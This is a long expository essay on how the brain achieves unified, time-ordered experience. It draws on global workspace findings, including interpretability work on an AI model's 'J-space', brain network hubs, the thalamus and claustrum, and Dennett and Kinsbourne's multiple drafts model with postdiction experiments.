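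For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the vector would affect the model's final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 pieces of text. This average gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary, and moving the vector in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word at some point. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment. They make up the part of the activity that the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors.

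This small part matters for more than speech. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer in 70% of 50 such problems. The researchers also replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the most active directions, the model's multi-step reasoning collapsed, but it could still classify text and answer many factual questions.

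Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcast, limited capacity and ignition. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to different questions about capitals, languages and continents, as expected if many processes read the same representation. Of 192 such swaps, 76 made the expected answer the model's top answer, and a stronger intervention raised that to 101, so the effect is real but far from complete. In a list of unrelated words, only about six remained active at once. To test for ignition, they gave the model a blend of two country names. Activity in the early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers it settled on one country or the other.

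The researchers do not claim that the model has the whole architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. It has no obviously separate processors and no loops within a single pass through the layers, and they are unsure whether competition for a place in the J-space is as sharp as ignition. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

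The outside commentaries that Anthropic invited are favourable but cautious. Dehaene and colleagues call the result a landmark and think it meets their criterion of global availability. They also note that the model had only moderate difficulty holding a concept in mind during arithmetic, less than their theory would lead them to expect in people. Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible AI consciousness, remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace and very uncertain about whether the model has experiences. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another model.

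Conduction delay cannot explain this structure, because each layer of the model starts only when the one before it has finished, so no layer has to act on out-of-date signals. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that writing an intermediate result once, in a form that many later steps can read, is useful. If brains developed a workspace for the same reason, its tolerance of delay may be a useful side effect. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing unity more directly by partitioning a model and seeing whether it can hold two workspaces that sometimes disagree, as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient can.

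## The view that unity comes from hubs, the thalamus or the claustrum

A global workspace needs a physical network that can carry a signal from any specialised area to all the others. Some researchers think the layout of that network explains much of the brain's unity, because only a few links separate any two areas and so even distant ones can act together. Others think a single structure beneath the cortex, either the thalamus or the claustrum, joins the areas.

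### How a few long links shorten paths

Each intermediate area adds its own response time to a signal's travel time, so one long axon can be faster than a chain of short ones. But the brain has room for only a limited number of long axons.

Small-world networks are a good compromise. *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks* (Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett, 2016) defines them by their high local clustering, which means that the areas linked to a given area tend to be linked to each other, and their short average path length. The path length between two areas is the smallest number of links a signal must cross to get from one to the other.

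Suppose twelve brain areas form four groups of three, with each area linked to the other two in its group. The groups stand in a row, and a single link joins each group to the next, with the two middle groups using different areas for their incoming and outgoing links. This network has 15 links. The shortest path between two areas averages 3.18 links, and the two most distant areas are 7 links apart. Adding one long link between the two end groups, joining areas that had links only within their own group, cuts the average to 2.52 and the greatest distance to 5. The network then has 7% more links and its paths are 21% shorter on average, while every group is still intact. If each step took 20 ms, the average trip would drop from 64 to 50 ms, provided the long link was not much slower than the others. Linking every pair directly would take 66 links, many of them long.

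Brain networks have a similar layout, according to the review *Building connectomes using diffusion MRI*. Areas that specialise in vision, hearing or movement form dense groups with mostly short connections, and a few long connections join the groups.

### A club of hubs

Some brain regions, called hubs, have far more long connections than others. In *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome* (2011), Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns asked whether the hubs form what network scientists call a rich club, a group with more links among its members than their large number of connections would produce by chance. They scanned 21 healthy people with diffusion imaging, which reconstructs bundles of axons from the way water moves along them, and divided the brain into 82 regions. They found a rich club of twelve regions, six on each side: the superior frontal cortex, the superior parietal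 cortex, the precuneus (a parietal region near the midline), the hippocampus, the putamen and the thalamus.

The shortest paths between regions outside the club passed through at least one of the twelve hubs in 89% of cases, compared with 32% for randomly chosen sets of twelve regions. About 66% of the paths used a direct link between two hubs, compared with 4% for the random sets. In simulations, destroying all the links between hubs reduced the network's global efficiency, a measure that is higher when paths are shorter, by 18%. The same amount of damage elsewhere reduced it by about 5% at most.

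*High-cost, high-capacity backbone for global brain communication* (2012), a follow-up study of 80 people, estimated that links between hubs accounted for 40% of the network's total communication cost, a measure based on the number and length of the reconstructed fibres. It also found that 69% of the shortest paths ran through the club. Many of these paths went from poorly connected regions to the hubs, across the club, and back out to poorly connected regions. Quanta Magazine's *In Brain's Rich Club, Meetings of the Mind* (2013) compares this with motorways, which make up a small part of the road surface but carry a large part of the traffic.

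Which regions belong to the rich club depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. When van den Heuvel and Sporns repeated the analysis with 1,170 small patches of cortex, the superior parietal cortex no longer stood out, but regions such as the posterior cingulate cortex did. The comparison with random sets of regions also favors the hubs, because any region with many links will lie on many paths. A fairer comparison is with a scrambled network in which every region keeps its number of links. Human hubs are still more densely linked to each other than those numbers alone would predict, and *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* (Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns, 2012) found the same in macaques. But the gap between 89% and 32% comes from the comparison with random sets, so part of it may reflect how many links the hubs have.

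A larger problem is that shortest paths help only if signals take them, and a neuron has no map of the network. *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* reports that when signals are routed with little information, hubs are easy to reach but poor places to start from. A signal moving at random soon reaches a hub, because many links lead there. But if the hub has twenty links and only one leads towards the destination, a signal leaving at random has a one in twenty chance of taking it.

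Broadcasting removes this problem, because a hub that sends the same content along all its links doesn't have to choose a destination. The club is therefore better suited to a global workspace than to messages between pairs of areas. Its links also suit ignition, which requires loops. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome* reports that 94% of the links between hubs in the rat run in both directions, compared with 62% of all links.

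### When most areas are already linked

Diffusion imaging can miss connections and show others that don't exist, so the best test of these ideas comes from animals whose connections can be traced directly. Researchers inject a dye into one area, where the ends of axons absorb it and carry it back to their cell bodies. *A Predictive Structural Model of the Primate Connectome* describes the largest data set of this kind for the macaque, with injections in 29 areas and counts of labelled neurons across 91.

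*The role of long range connections* (2013) reports that the new tracing found 66% of the possible connections among cortical areas. This was a surprise, because a well-known compilation from 1991 had recorded only about a third of the possible connections among visual areas. In *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (2013), Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues argued that such high density undermines the evidence that the cortex is a small-world network. In the mouse, about 97% of the possible connections exist, according to *The fractal brain*, a 2022 review.

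In a network of 29 areas where 66% of pairs have a direct link, nearly all the other pairs can connect through one intermediate area, because each pair has 27 candidates. The average path length is then 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34 links. A random network with the same number of links would have the same average, so the brain's short paths are no longer evidence of special design. By this measure, a hub is also unnecessary, because almost any area could serve as the intermediate.

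But this treats every link as equal, when their strengths vary enormously. In the macaque data, a connection could consist of anywhere from one labelled neuron to 262,279. One neuron among the thousands that drive a cortical cell will rarely determine whether it fires, so a direct link may be too weak to carry a message in time. Much of the earlier picture returns when researchers take strength into account. *Small Worldness in Dense and Weighted Connectomes* found that human networks weighted by strength kept their small-world structure at every density, whereas dense unweighted ones lost it. A reanalysis of the macaque data, *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*, still found a rich club after weighting. Five of its six best-connected areas are in the frontal lobe.

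Distance also makes a difference. More than 70% of the connections in the macaque cortex reach no further than 2.5 mm, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Researchers gain new insights into brain neuronal networks*, and the links between distant areas are scarce. *Predictability of cortico-cortical connections in the mammalian brain* gives the rule:

probability of an axon of length *l* ∝ e^(−λ*l*)

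In the macaque λ is 0.19 per millimetre, so the average axon is about 5 mm long. An axon of 30 mm is e^(0.19 × 20), or about 45, times rarer than one of 10 mm. A model with this single rule reproduces many features of the real network, including its efficiency and its dense core. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* (Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz, 2025) reports that the model also accounts for many properties of the connections between regions of the fruit fly's brain.

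The distance rule weakens the argument that the brain acquired hubs in order to unify itself, because a dense core may appear in any brain that saves wire. A core that arose as a by-product could still unify the brain, but the layout alone cannot show that the mind's unity depends on it. To show that, researchers have to record from a hub or interfere with it while a person perceives something, and they have done this most successfully in the thalamus.

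### The thalamus as a gate

The thalamus is a pair of egg-shaped structures near the middle of the brain. Almost all sensory signals pass through it on the way to the cortex, and the cortex sends signals back, forming loops. It consists of many clusters of neurons, called nuclei. Some pass on signals from the senses, while higher-order nuclei mostly exchange signals with the cortex. Thalamic nuclei tend to project to cortical areas that are also directly connected to each other, a pattern that *Involvement of the claustrum in the cortico-basal ganglia circuitry* calls the replication principle. Two such areas can therefore communicate directly or through the thalamus, and the thalamic route is the kind of relay that can synchronize them with zero lag.

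A thin layer of inhibitory neurons, the thalamic reticular nucleus, could control this traffic. It sends its axons back to roughly the same part of the thalamus that sends it signals. *A thalamic reticular networking model of consciousness* (Min, 2010) proposes that the nucleus acts as a filter, determining which loops between thalamus and cortex synchronise and so what a person perceives.

The proposal was hard to test because electrodes on the scalp barely register activity in the thalamus. In 2025, Zepeng Fang, Mingsha Zhang and colleagues published in *Science* recordings from inside the thalamus. Five patients had electrodes there and in the prefrontal cortex as part of treatment for chronic headaches. They looked for a striped pattern so faint that they saw it only some of the time, and answered with an eye movement. They could not prepare their answer during a delay after the pattern,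 and the researchers matched the eye movements for seen and unseen patterns, so activity related to answering was less likely to be mistaken for activity related to seeing.

In their review of such studies, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) explain that patterns patients saw and patterns they missed produced different activity in all the recorded nuclei from about 200 ms. The difference was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, both higher-order groups, than in the ventral nuclei. Signals flowed mainly from the higher-order nuclei to the lateral prefrontal cortex. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reports that the phase of a slow thalamic rhythm (2 to 8 Hz) drove the coupling between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. Activity in these areas predicted whether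 a patient had seen the pattern better than it predicted the pattern's contrast or the direction of the eye movement.

A rhythm this slow would make conduction delay a minor problem. One cycle lasts 125 to 500 ms, so a delay of 10 ms between thalamus and cortex gives a latency ratio of 0.02 to 0.08.

Other recordings partly support this. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, recorded a voltage change in the thalamus in response to faces that people reported seeing. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of six patients, found that slow rhythms in both regions predicted whether a person would detect a target, and that the thalamus accounted for the prefrontal cortex's contribution.

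There is also some causal evidence. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) reports an experiment that aimed ultrasound at different parts of the thalamus in healthy people looking at barely visible objects. At one setting, ultrasound to the ventral part of the front of the thalamus made people better at recognising the objects. But the same setting made them worse at sorting objects into categories, whichever part of the thalamus was targeted, so the ultrasound did not simply open a gate.

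The strongest part of the case is the order of events in Fang's data, where the thalamus was ahead of the prefrontal cortex. But the team had electrodes only in those two places, so they could not tell whether the visual cortex had already determined what the patient saw and passed the result to the thalamus. *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* found that stimulating the middle of the thalamus changed people's conscious experience, but also that signals from some cortical sites into the thalamus were stronger than signals in the opposite direction. Stockart and colleagues consider it open whether the thalamic response is part of the experience or happens just before or after it.

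The thalamus could be a gate without being an integrator, because a gate can let a signal through without holding its content. To show integration, researchers would have to find information about several senses or several objects combined in the thalamus before it appears combined in the cortex. The effects of damage are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Interactions between phasic alerting and consciousness in the fronto-striatal network* notes that thalamic lesions can alter a person's state of consciousness or cause neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on one side. Changes of state show that the thalamus helps to keep the cortex awake, and stimulating it can also restore some signs of wakefulness in anaesthetised animals. But a divided mind would need an awake cortex too, so these effects don't show that the thalamus unifies the mind.

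### The claustrum as a conductor

The claustrum is a thin, irregular sheet of neurons in each hemisphere, just beneath the insula. It has two-way connections with most cortical areas. In a 2005 paper, Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that these connections made it a good place to combine information from the senses. They compared the claustrum to a conductor and the cortex to an orchestra.

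*The claustrum's proposed role in consciousness* summarises Crick's earlier criteria for the neurons responsible for conscious perception. They should be central in the brain's wiring and not too close to the primary sensory or motor areas, they should involve several senses, and their activity should follow what a person experiences, even when that differs from what reaches the senses. The claustrum clearly meets the first condition. *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum* describes Crick and Koch's suggestion that information might travel in waves through the claustrum's sheet of neurons, and that these neurons might be especially sensitive to the timing of their inputs.

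*A New Perspective on Delusional States* illustrates the idea with a charging bull, whose movement, hoofbeats and vibration reach the brain through three senses with different delays. If all three signals converge on one sheet of neurons, that sheet could smooth out the timing differences locally, over much shorter distances than those between the sensory areas, and send back one coordinated signal. The delays on the way in and out would remain, but distant sensory areas would no longer have to coordinate directly.

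The proposal predicts that individual claustral neurons, or at least groups of neighbouring ones, respond to more than one sense. In monkeys, most claustral neurons respond to only one, according to *The mystery of claustral neural circuits*. That doesn't rule out integration across the claustrum as a whole. *The claustrum in review* adds that later work has cast doubt on the claustrum's connections with the thalamus, which were part of Crick and Koch's argument.

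Interest in the claustrum revived in 2014, when Mohamad Koubeissi and colleagues described a 54-year-old woman with epilepsy who had an electrode near her left claustrum. *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation* reports that each time they stimulated the site at 14 milliamps for 3 to 10 seconds, she stopped reading, stared blankly and no longer responded to commands. She recovered as soon as the current stopped and remembered nothing of what had happened. Lower currents did not have this effect.

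The case attracted attention because it looked like a switch for consciousness. But *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception, salience, sleep*, a 2022 review, points out that the electrode was in the extreme capsule, a band of fibres beside the claustrum. A strong current there could affect many cortical areas through those fibres. The review also describes a later study in which Stephan Bickel and Josef Parvizi stimulated five patients through electrodes that partly overlapped with the claustrum. Four felt something in their bodies, such as pressure in the mouth or hot flushes, but none reported any change in awareness.

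Neither result is decisive, because the woman's loss of responsiveness may have come from neighbouring tissue, and Bickel and Parvizi may have affected too little of the claustrum to disrupt it. Still, the five patients who showed no effect are stronger evidence than the one patient whose electrode was outside the claustrum, particularly since the claustrum is so thin that any current large enough to affect much of it will also reach other tissue.

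In 2015 Aileen Chau and colleagues studied 171 combat veterans with penetrating head wounds. Damage to the claustrum was associated with longer periods of unconsciousness, but not with more frequent ones. This suggests that the claustrum matters more for regaining consciousness than for maintaining it. But wounds rarely destroy both claustra without damaging nearby tissue, so the study cannot show what a person without any claustrum would be like.

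Animal studies suggest that the claustrum can influence much of the cortex at once, often by silencing it. In mice, Kimiya Narikiyo and colleagues found in 2020 that activating claustral neurons with light made many cortical areas go quiet together and then become active again, as they do during the slow waves of sleep. Destroying these neurons weakened slow waves in the frontal cortex. In older studies of cats, stimulating the claustrum produced a brief burst of firing in the cortex followed by a long suppression. In anaesthetised rats, stimulating the area of the claustrum deepened the anaesthesia, according to *Electrical Stimulation in the Claustrum Area Induces a Deepening of Isoflurane Anesthesia*.

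This offers another explanation for Koubeissi's patient. If strong stimulation of the claustrum silences the cortex, it could make someone unresponsive even if the claustrum plays no part in combining the senses. The claustrum would then be a coordinator of rest more than of perception. Research on waking animals suggests a role in attention instead. *The mystery of claustral neural circuits* reports that animals with inactivated claustral neurons are more easily distracted from a rewarded task. *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, a 2021 review, concludes that recent work does not support the binding role that Crick and Koch proposed for the human claustrum.

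Researchers could test the proposal more directly by teaching an animal to respond only when a sight and a sound match, and then silencing both claustra. If the claustrum combines the senses, the animal should still respond correctly to the sight or the sound alone but fail when it has to compare them. If the claustrum mainly helps the animal ignore distractions, the animal should do well on all three tasks without distractions and badly on all three with them.

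### The price of a centre

A single integrator would need far less wiring than direct links between all regions. Joining each of the 82 regions in van den Heuvel and Sporns's map to all the others would take 82 × 81 ÷ 2 = 3,321 links. With one region as the centre, it would take 81, and any two regions would be at most two links apart. Like a workspace, the centre would also give every region the same order of events.

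The detour slows communication between neighbouring regions, though. Suppose the centre lies 7 cm from every region and signals travel at 5 m/s. A signal then takes 14 ms to reach the centre and 14 ms to travel from there to its destination, plus the time the centre needs to respond. Two regions 2 cm apart could send the signal directly in 4 ms. For a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, the detour raises the latency ratio from 0.16 to at least 1.12. A brain that sent everything through the centre would lose its fast local processing, so a centre makes sense only for the small part of the traffic that the whole brain needs.

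The centre would also be a bottleneck. If each of the other 81 regions sent it one message per gamma cycle, it would receive 3,240 messages a second, and it could only merge them, queue them or drop most of them. This may be why the workspace is limited to one content at a time. *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks* simulated messages moving through the macaque's cortical network, and found that the network favours speed over volume and reliability, compared with random networks whose areas have the same numbers of links.

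If a single centre connected all the brain's regions, its failure would cut every region off from every other. Twelve hubs that share the work are safer. In van den Heuvel and Sporns's simulation, the network kept 82% of its efficiency after losing all the links between hubs, although the hubs kept their links to other regions. The links between hubs take a lot of resources because they are long, and they become harder to fit in as brains get larger. Among the proposed centres, the thalamus comes closest to being a single point of failure, since damage to it can impair consciousness as a whole. But a structure can be indispensable because it keeps the cortex running, as the heart does, without being where the cortex's activity comes together.

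## The view that the brain assembles its timeline afterwards

In *Time and the observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that there is no place in the brain where everything comes together, and therefore no instant at which it does. They rejected the assumption behind the search for a centre, that signals from different parts of the brain must meet somewhere before a person can have a single experience. On their view, the brain works out the order of events, and the order a person experiences need not match the order in which neurons registered them.

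### An observer with no finish line

We usually time an observation by when the signal reaches the observer. A person watching distant fireworks sees the flash before hearing the bang because light travels faster than sound. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that this works only while we can treat the observer as a point. Inside the head, the observer is spread over a large volume of tissue that conducts signals slowly. A flash might reach the speech areas before a click does, while the click reaches the motor areas before the flash. Which came first for the observer then depends on which area we use to time the signals, and nothing in the brain's anatomy makes one area the right choice.

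Dennett and Kinsbourne reject the idea that contents appear on an inner stage in the order a person experiences them. They call this stage the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that signals became conscious when they reached the pineal gland. Scientists gave up his idea long ago, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many still imagine such a stage. In their multiple drafts model, each brain area detects its feature once and does not have to send the result elsewhere to be inspected again. Many partial interpretations exist at the same time, and the brain revises them over hundreds of milliseconds. Some fade without trace, while others affect what the person says, does or remembers. No version is final, so what someone reports depends partly on when an experimenter asks.

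If arrival times don't settle the order of events, the brain needs another way to get it right. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. Fifteen days after negotiators signed a truce in Belgium, British soldiers fought and lost the Battle of New Orleans because the news had not arrived. Suppose word of the battle reached Calcutta on day 35 and word of the truce on day 40. The commander there could still put the two events in the right order, even though the news arrived in the wrong one, because letters carry dates.

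Neural signals don't carry a record of when they were sent. Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that the brain lines them up by their content, much as a film editor can align a soundtrack by matching the sounds to the pictures. Precise timing matters only where a circuit first detects a difference in time. For example, cells must register which of two points lit up first to tell leftward from rightward motion, and cells in a rabbit's eye already do this. The signal for rightward motion can then travel to the rest of the brain at any speed. This would explain why, in a study Efron published in 1973, people could easily tell apart sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in the order of their two parts, even when the parts were too close together for them to say which came first.

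### Rewriting a memory or delaying an experience

In 1976 Kolers and von Grünau flashed a red spot and, 200 ms later, a green spot a short distance away. People saw a single spot that moved across and abruptly turned green halfway. This illusion, called colour phi, is puzzling because people report seeing the colour change before the spot reached the second position, yet the brain had no information about the second colour until the green spot appeared.

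One explanation is that the brain delays the experience. It holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, infers that the spot moved, and then shows the person the whole sequence. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after show trials, because the falsehood is in place before the audience sees anything. The other explanation is that the brain rewrites the memory. The person sees a still red spot and then a still green one, and a false memory of movement immediately replaces both. They call this "Orwellian", after the ministry in George Orwell's novel that rewrites the historical record.

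A reaction-time experiment would not settle the matter. In a thought experiment by Dennett and Kinsbourne, people press a button as soon as they see the red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press equally quickly whether or not a green spot follows. They cite evidence that deliberate responses take little longer than the physical minimum, which leaves no room for a hidden wait of 200 ms. If so, the person saw the red spot before the green one appeared, as the rewriting explanation requires. But someone who favours delay can reply that the person responded to the red spot before becoming conscious of it.

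Both explanations fit the button press, the report and what the experience is like for the person, who could not tell correctly remembering an illusion from instantly misremembering two still spots. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the explanations differ only in where they put the line between what happens before an experience and what happens after it, and that no fact determines where the line goes.

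The lack of a test doesn't show that there is no fact. In a published reply, the philosopher Ned Block accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of begging the question against phenomenal consciousness. Their argument also assumes that no functional change in the brain marks the moment when something becomes conscious. Evidence could count for or against this assumption. If ignition, the sudden spread of activity in workspace theory, is such a change, then a revision before ignition alters the experience and a revision after it alters the memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne could still say that ignition is an arbitrary dividing line, but it looks less arbitrary if brain activity really does go one of two ways at that point.

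### Taps, rings and flashes

Researchers call it postdiction when a later event changes how a person perceives an earlier one. One example is the cutaneous rabbit, a touch illusion that Geldard and Sherrick described in 1972. Mechanical tappers deliver, for example, five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 ms between taps. People feel the taps hop up the arm in even steps, starting with the second tap. When no taps follow at the elbow, they feel all five at the wrist. With 50 ms gaps, the first elbow tap comes 200 ms after the second wrist tap, yet it can change where a person feels that earlier tap. Workspace theorists quoted in *Time consciousness* take the illusion as evidence that conscious perception is slow.

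In the flash-lag illusion, a light flashes in the middle of a moving ring but seems to trail behind it. One explanation was that the brain makes up for its delays by predicting where the ring will be. In 2000 David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski tested this by changing what the ring did after the flash. When the ring stopped, the flash looked centred, and when it reversed, the flash appeared shifted the opposite way. The ring's path before the flash was the same each time, so a prediction based on that path should have produced the same illusion. They found that movement up to about 80 ms after the flash affected what people saw.

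In the Salk Institute's *We Live In The Past, Salk Scientists Discover* (2000), Eagleman compares this to live television, which goes out a few seconds late so that editors can cut things. His comparison assumes the brain delays the experience, but the results would be the same if people saw the ring correctly for a moment and then misremembered it.

Prediction probably plays some part too. *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position* reports that parts of the visual system represent a moving object at a place that signals from the eyes could not yet have indicated. *Dynamic predictive coding* describes experiments by Hogendoorn and colleagues in which a moving object unexpectedly reversed. Quick responses showed effects of prediction, and slower ones showed effects of postdiction. The multiple drafts model would lead one to expect this, since an early question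 gets an early draft. But researchers still disagree about what causes the flash-lag illusion, according to Illusions Index's *Flash-lag Illusion*.

### Seeing something after it has gone

Later events can also affect whether a person sees something at all. Mind Hacks' *a retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013) describes an experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues in which stripes appeared for 50 ms in one of two empty circles on a screen. People had to say which way the stripes tilted. One of the circles also dimmed briefly, at some point between 400 ms before the stripes and 400 ms after them. When the dimming came after the stripes had vanished and drew attention to the circle where they had been, people judged the tilt more accurately and reported seeing the stripes more clearly.

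The late cue might only have protected a memory of stripes that people had already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They asked 17 people to rotate a second set of stripes until it matched the first. The errors of people who saw the stripes should cluster around the correct angle, while those of people who guessed should spread evenly over all angles. The researchers therefore fitted the errors with a mixture:

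distribution of errors = *g* × even spread + (1 − *g*) × cluster around the correct angle

Here *g* is the proportion of guesses. A cue that only sharpens a memory should make the cluster narrower, while a cue that brings missed stripes to awareness should reduce *g*. Cues that came 100 or 400 ms after the stripes mostly reduced *g*.

Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that late cues also help when people don't have to remember the target for a later prompt. Together, these results are good evidence that a late cue does more than sharpen a memory. But they don't rule out rewriting, because someone who saw the stripes and completely forgot them within 400 ms would also have to guess, and a timely cue might prevent the forgetting.

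The late cue doesn't recover everything. preLights' *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) describes experiments in which a word appeared for 12 to 48 ms among patterns that made it hard to see. About 200 ms after the word disappeared, people heard a cue. If the cue was related in meaning, they were better at detecting and identifying the word, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals. In further experiments, cues improved judgements of the word's case when they came before it, but not when they came after. The word's meaning seems to have remained available after its appearance had faded.

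This helps a brain with slow connections, because if a signal leaves a trace that lasts 400 ms, it doesn't have to arrive at the same moment as other signals. The slowest path in the earlier table of delays takes 30 ms, so there is time for many exchanges before the trace disappears.

### Features that merge over hundreds of milliseconds

If a red disc and a green disc appear in the same place in rapid succession, people see one yellow disc. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) describes a similar effect with verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with a small sideways shift between them. Two verniers with opposite shifts appeared one after the other, for 60 ms in total, and people saw a single vernier that combined them. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head, applied up to 400 ms after the verniers, made the shift of either the first or the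 second more dominant, depending on the pulse's timing.

Herzog and colleagues infer that people could not have been conscious of the vernier until then. The data don't establish this, because people might have seen a merged vernier earlier, and the pulse might then have changed the record they consulted when they answered.

In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) used scalp electrodes to look for the stages of this process. Their 18 participants watched a line in the centre of the screen, followed by pairs of lines farther and farther out, which looked like two streams moving apart. If one line had a shift, the whole stream seemed to have it. If two lines had opposite shifts, people could not report the shifts separately and answered at chance. Earlier experiments had shown that this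 merging lasts about 290 to 450 ms, and that people can report two shifts separately if they are more than about 450 ms apart.

A computer program could tell from the electrical activity that a line had a shift, and when the shift had appeared. It detected the shift 240 ms into the sequence when it was in the first line, and at 330 and 370 ms when it was in lines shown 100 and 200 ms later. The brain therefore kept a record of the timing that people could not report. This activity was strongest at the back of the head. A later pattern, strongest towards the top, distinguished trials on which people reported the shift correctly from trials on which they did not.

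Menétrey and colleagues interpret the change from the earlier pattern to the later one as the shift from unconscious processing to the merged percept. They acknowledge that the later pattern may reflect the decision about what to report, and that the time of a neural event does not show when the experience happens. Dennett and Kinsbourne drew the same distinction with the letters to Calcutta.

### Lining up sight and sound

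When a drummer hits a drum, the light reaches an observer before the sound does, but people react faster to sounds than to lights. Ernst Pöppel found a difference of 30 to 40 ms in how quickly they pressed a button. Sound travels roughly 10 m in that time, so he estimated that light and sound from an event about 10 m away become available in the brain together. If the difference is 35 ms and sound travels at 343 m/s, then

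lag of sound behind sight in the brain = distance ÷ 343 m/s − 35 ms

When someone talks 1 m away, the sound is 32 ms ahead of the sight. When a drummer plays 25 m away, the sound is 38 ms behind, and at 100 m it is 257 ms behind.

Whether people notice these lags depends on the integration window, the span of time within which the brain treats separate signals as belonging to one moment. Herzog and colleagues report that people need a gap of about 20 to 50 ms to tell which of two stimuli came first, whether the stimuli reach one sense or two. The lags at 1 m and 25 m fall in that range, so many people would struggle to tell whether the sight or the sound came first. At 100 m the lag is obvious. The window therefore lets the brain treat sight and sound as simultaneous over a range of distances without delaying either signal.

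The similar thresholds might reflect a timing mechanism shared by all the senses, a kind of central clock. Any such mechanism must come after separate processing in each sense, because two clicks can be distinguished when only 1 to 3 ms apart, while two flashes must be about 25 ms apart. However, practice at judging order in one sense does not transfer to another, which makes a shared mechanism less likely.

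The brain can also adjust to a regular lag. After people are exposed for a while to sounds that trail the matching sights, they judge that lag to be closer to simultaneous. To do this, the brain only has to assume that the two signals come from the same event and treat the usual gap between them as zero, without measuring its own delays.

Moutoussis and Zeki found that even within vision, people perceive an object's colour before its motion. If an object turns from red to green at the instant it reverses direction, people should therefore briefly match the new colour with the old direction. The simplest explanation is that the brain takes longer to process motion and that people perceive each feature when it is ready. Dennett and Kinsbourne would reply that the time at which a brain area finishes processing a feature does not determine when that feature seems to occur. Still, the finding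 shows that the brain's editing is imperfect, since briefly delaying the colour would have aligned it with the same object's motion.

### Whether perception comes in frames

Herzog and colleagues explain the merging of features with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the brain analyses the scene unconsciously and almost continuously, with fine time resolution. It registers timing as a label, as it does colour or tilt. In the second stage, when the analysis settles into a stable state, the person becomes conscious of all the features at once. On this view, someone shown a green line for 50 ms experiences it only afterwards, as a green line that lasted 50 ms, and the experience itself does not last 50 ms. The researchers compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute.

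The main alternative is that perception is continuous but blurred, so that at each moment a person experiences an average of the recent past. Herzog and colleagues reply that people would then see the first vernier's shift, then a mixture, then the second's. In fact, they see one unchanging vernier. In *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) similarly argue against Fekete and colleagues that a sliding window of this kind cannot explain apparent motion.

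Peter White has criticised the idea that perception comes in frames, partly because no single frame length fits the evidence. People see two discs as simultaneous when they appear about 40 ms apart, which suggests frames at least that long. Yet they can see motion when two stimuli are only 3 ms apart, a difference that 40 ms frames would miss.

Herzog's group also rejects regular frames. In its model, updates have no fixed length and happen only when the analysis settles, so White's criticism is less of a problem for it. But a model that allows updates of any length is harder to refute unless researchers can identify the settled states independently, which Herzog and colleagues acknowledge still needs to be done. They also say that no experiment can determine what a person perceives between updates. The last percept might persist, or there might be no perception until the next update. The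 model therefore requires a line between unconscious processing and experience, which Dennett and Kinsbourne say the brain does not have.

### One order without one clock

Both accounts imply that a system can present one consistent order of events without synchronising its parts, provided that it accepts some delay. Suppose that a flash registers in one area at 0 ms and takes 26 ms to reach the speech areas, while a touch registers elsewhere at 10 ms and takes 5 ms. The speech areas receive the touch at 15 ms and the flash at 26 ms, in the wrong order. If the signals carry some clue to when the events happened, the speech areas can correct the order, but only once both have arrived. In general,

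earliest time at which the order is certain = time of the event + longest delay in the system

If the longest delay is 30 ms, an area has to wait until 30 ms after an event to be sure that all signals from earlier events have arrived. The postdiction effects lasted from 80 to 450 ms, about three to fifteen times as long, so conduction delay can explain only a small part of the wait. The brain probably uses the rest to choose the most plausible scene, because the image on the retina usually fits many.

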